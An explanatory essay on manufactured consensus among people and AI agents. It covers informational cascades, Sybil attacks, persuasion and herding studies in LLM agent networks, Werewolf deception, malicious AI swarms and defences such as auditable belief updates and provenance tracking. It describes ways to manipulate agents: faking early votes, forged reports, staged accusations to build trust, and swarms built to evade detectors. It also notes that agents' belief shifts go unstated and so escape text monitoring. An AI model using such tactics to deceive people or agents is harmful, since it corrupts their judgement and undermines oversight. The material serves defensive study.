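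Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) analyse a similar process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Their model can be applied to buyers deciding in turn whether to drop a supplier that is 50% likely to be insolvent. Each buyer privately reads a report that is right 75% of the time. She drops the supplier if she thinks it is probably insolvent, keeps it if she thinks it is probably sound, and tosses a coin if she thinks the two are equally likely.

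Ann reads a bad report and drops the supplier. Ben then drops it too. Cara, who is next, has a good report.

Cara can tell that Ann's report was bad, which makes the odds of insolvency 3 to 1. Ben's decision is weaker evidence, because he might have had a good report, estimated a 50% chance of insolvency and dropped the supplier on a coin toss. He would drop an insolvent supplier with a probability of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and a solvent one with a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. His decision therefore multiplies the odds by 0.875 / 0.625 = 1.4, which raises them to 4.2 to 1. Cara's own good report divides them by three, which leaves 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance of insolvency. She rightly drops the supplier despite her good report.

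But Cara would also have dropped the supplier if her report had been bad, so the next buyer learns nothing from her decision. He faces the same odds of 4.2 to 1 and drops the supplier too. When the hundredth buyer decides, 99 others have dropped the supplier, but their decisions still imply only an 81% chance that it is insolvent. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. With reports this accurate, about one cascade in five is wrong.

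An attacker could start a cascade by faking the first two decisions, provided later buyers believed they were genuine. Everyone else would then spread the false belief without further effort from the attacker.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they contain so little evidence. Suppose a good report with a ratio of 2.5, slightly weaker than a private one, becomes public. The odds of insolvency fall from 4.2 to 1.68, and a buyer who also has a good private report now puts the chance at 36% and keeps the supplier. Her decision depends on her private report again, so later buyers can learn from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if about ten public reports, each as accurate as a private one, appear over 1,000 decisions, the chance of ending in the correct cascade rises from 81% to 98%.

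Buyers could also share their reports instead of only their decisions. Banerjee suggests stopping the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice. A company that runs several AI agents could similarly have each one record its judgement before it reads the others'.

### One attacker with many identities

An attacker who can easily create accounts can fake agreement without persuading anyone else. If the purchasing agent follows the majority of reviewers, an attacker can outvote ten honest reviewers by adding eleven fake ones. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur points out that many networks use redundancy to protect themselves from faulty or hostile members, and that one member with many identities undermines this protection. He proves that, without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic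 assumptions, such as every participant having equal resources.

Certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. But the certifying authority has to make sure that each participant gets exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. It also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

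A company can create false agreement among its own agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents that share an underlying model, document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than three messages suggest. If the purchasing agent asks two copies of itself to check a forged report, all three may accept it for the same reason.

### Persuasion in networks of agents

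Agents can also pass on a persuader's claims without being told to. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations with four models, five networks and 55 policy statements. Each network had 18 to 42 language-model agents, with connections taken from real Twitter accounts. One agent argued for a statement, or two argued on opposite sides, while the others read a feed and could post, comment or share. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked every agent a seven-point question about the statement and used the probabilities of its answers to calculate a belief between 0 and 1.

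With a single persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader's position, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. With two opposing persuaders, average beliefs ended much closer to the view the model had stated without discussion.

With two persuaders, the researchers could separate the effects of direct and relayed messages. Over a whole run, direct exposure to the persuader arguing against the statement was associated with an agent shifting 0.22 to 0.32 towards that side. Messages from the same persuader that other agents relayed were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053. The relayed effect is small, but a reader could easily mistake a relayed message for a second opinion. These are associations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign who saw which message. The corresponding estimates with one persuader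 were near zero, and agents' starting beliefs depended on their position in the network.

Agents also rarely said they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal, and 12.4% softened a position. Someone monitoring only the text would have missed most of these changes.

Vote counts may be more dangerous than arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48 newly generated ones. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents worked alone, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing the counts shifted the models' choices from their independent ones about nine times as much as it shifted people's in a comparable experiment, or four times as much when the list was also sorted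 by popularity. With the sorted list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents working alone did, for all 13 models. An attacker would therefore need to control only the early votes.

The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to and downloaded real songs. More capable models also followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result with the ranked list. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a different herding experiment, in which agents read a summary of how others had voted. When agents had to work out the others' opinions from a round-table discussion, the herding shrank considerably and sometimes vanished. Hiding the running totals may therefore be a simple defence.

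### Accusations in Werewolf

The value of agreement also depends on what the speakers want. In the party game Werewolf, villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among them, while the wolves try to get villagers voted out. Yang, Wu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, 2026) had language models play 200 seven-player games and identified 1,224 messages that cast suspicion on another player. They then gave the game history to 40 open-weight model configurations playing as villagers. Each rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (certainly a villager) to +3 (certainly a wolf), then reported how much the message changed those ratings.

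A direct accusation raised the model's suspicion of the accused by 0.98 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if the accuser was a wolf. When the model already trusted the accuser, the increases were 0.94 for villagers and 0.96 for wolves. A model that has mistaken a wolf for a villager has no reason to treat the wolf's accusation differently, so its response to the accusation may be reasonable even though it was wrong to trust the wolf.

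Accusations from players the model distrusts are a better test. Wolves rarely gain by exposing one another, so an accusation from a suspected wolf should usually make the accused look more innocent. When a distrusted wolf accused another player, models with at least 30 billion parameters lowered their suspicion of that player by 0.12 points, but those with up to 4 billion raised it by 0.30. The study didn't include the leading closed models. Each model also saw a reminder of its earlier rating, which may have affected the size of the changes.

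Direct accusations also made the accuser look more innocent, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 for wolves, so each accusation can make the next one more convincing. Li and colleagues describe how two wolves could exploit this by having one accuse the other. When the village votes out the accused wolf, the surviving wolf gains a reputation for honesty. Because the staged disagreement makes the two look like opponents, an observer might take any earlier agreement between them as independent.

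### AI swarms: observed and forecast

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that someone could use all these weaknesses against the public at once. Their article, published in *Science* in 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

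The evidence so far is about the components of such a swarm. Deepfakes and invented news outlets appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Language models have changed people's minds in one-to-one experiments. Older campaigns, run by people, are less alarming. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

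The rest is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims". They expect one operator could run thousands of personas, place them in communities that don't normally talk to each other, and make a fringe opinion look like common sense in each one. The personas could test millions of small variations and keep whatever worked. Varied writing and irregular posting times would defeat detectors that look for accounts that behave alike. None of the cases in the article is a swarm of this kind, so nobody knows how much one would change opinions. A swarm would also have to win people's attention, which the 2016 operation mostly failed to do outside a small group.

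Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether posts are true. But real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar messages. Attackers could imitate such movements, or get real people silenced by accusing them of being bots.

### Auditable belief updates

An AI agent can defend itself by checking each change of belief before storing it. Li and colleagues propose a system in which a language model first extracts the claim, the evidence for it and the change of belief it would justify from an incoming message. Software then checks identities, timestamps and signatures, and traces each source back to its origin, so that several posts with one origin count as shared evidence. Finally, the system accepts, reduces or rejects the change, or holds it for further checks, and records the decision and the evidence.

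The maximum change it allows is

largest change = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, including its independence; u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim; and r measures signs of pressure, such as urgency, emotional language or unsupported repetition. All three run from 0 to 1, and the developer sets the scale with η. For agents in groups, a separate term reduces the influence of agreement that is poorly supported, coordinated or limited to one cluster of sources.

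In the strongest test of the prototype, a GPT-4o-mini agent faced four-round attacks that included repeated claims from one source and small changes that added up. Without protection, the agent stored a harmful update in 74 of 240 cases. A list of verified sources reduced this to 24, and the full system to zero, without blocking any of 219 legitimate updates. When Li and colleagues removed the checks for shared origins and accumulated change, the number returned to 74. Zero failures in 240 cases is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.6%.

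Other results are more mixed. On 1,013 deceptive requests that combined images and text, the system reduced unsafe answers from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless requests. A simpler filter that used a language model's yes-or-no judgement let through fewer unsafe answers (3.7%) but blocked a quarter of harmless requests. In a test of attacks on an agent's choice of tools, a plain list of trusted tools did as well as the full system. Li and colleagues leave tests of forged records of origin and corrupted source registries to future work, although an attacker who knew about the system would probably target those first.

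They also haven't measured how much extra work the checks would require. Each update needs at least one extra language model step, and its sources have to be traced. At the 2.5% error rate, an agent that handled 1,000 harmless messages a day would wrongly block about 25, and someone would have to review them. The records are also sensitive, since a score for how easily a belief could be manipulated would be very useful to a manipulator.

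### How the checks could silence an honest minority

Suppose 40 people who live near a factory report the same illness. They know each other, use the same clinic, post in the same week and sound frightened. The system could treat these as signs of correlated sources, coordination and emotional pressure, and group the reports into a single cluster. Even if every report is true and separate, together they might have less influence than one reassuring statement from the factory's verified account.

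The formula that limits how much an agent can change its belief makes this worse. With η = 1, evidence quality of 0.8 and a pressure score of 0.1, an agent with an uncertainty of 0.2 may change its belief by up to 0.58, while an agent with an uncertainty of 0.8 may change it by only 0.14. Under Bayes' rule, the less certain agent should generally change its belief more when good evidence arrives. The system would therefore be slowest to learn about neglected subjects, where a minority is most likely to know something that others don't. The four-round test would not have revealed this, because its legitimate corrections came from trusted sources.

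Giving extra weight to lone dissenters isn't safe either. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models moved most of the way from a consensus towards a single source's estimate when that source described a plausible method. Adding mathematically impossible statistics persuaded them nearly as well as adding valid ones. The models criticised the same claims when asked to review them in isolation, so an agent could examine a dissenter's evidence separately before comparing it with the consensus.

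The system's option to hold a claim for further checks is probably the best protection for the people near the factory, provided someone investigates. A developer could test this by giving the system true claims that only one community makes and counting how many it blocks or leaves on hold.

### Proof of personhood and provenance

Proof of personhood, which verifies that each account belongs to a different person, would stop one attacker from posing as five people but wouldn't stop five employees of a rival from posting the same report. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules can also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people post anonymously after verification.

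Provenance tracking records where a claim came from and how it travelled. It addresses the purchasing agent's problem more directly because the agent needs to know how many investigations took place. One person may have carried out several, while a thousand people may have shared a rumour without investigating it.

| Defence | What it checks | What it misses | Main risk to honest minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
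| Proof of personhood | Whether the accounts belong to different people | Real people who repeat one claim | Excludes people without documents and exposes those who need anonymity |
| Provenance tracking | Whether the reports have a common origin | Liars who coordinate without copying | Discounts witnesses who must hide their identity |
| Auditable updates | Whether the evidence justifies the change of belief | False evidence with a convincing record | Discounts claims that come from one community |

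If five verified people post the credit report, an agent that relies only on proof of personhood may still become 99.6% sure that the supplier is insolvent. Provenance tracking lowers its confidence to 50% by showing that all five copied one report. If that report is forged, the agent's confidence should still be 20%, but the agent can discover the forgery only by asking the agency that supposedly wrote the report.
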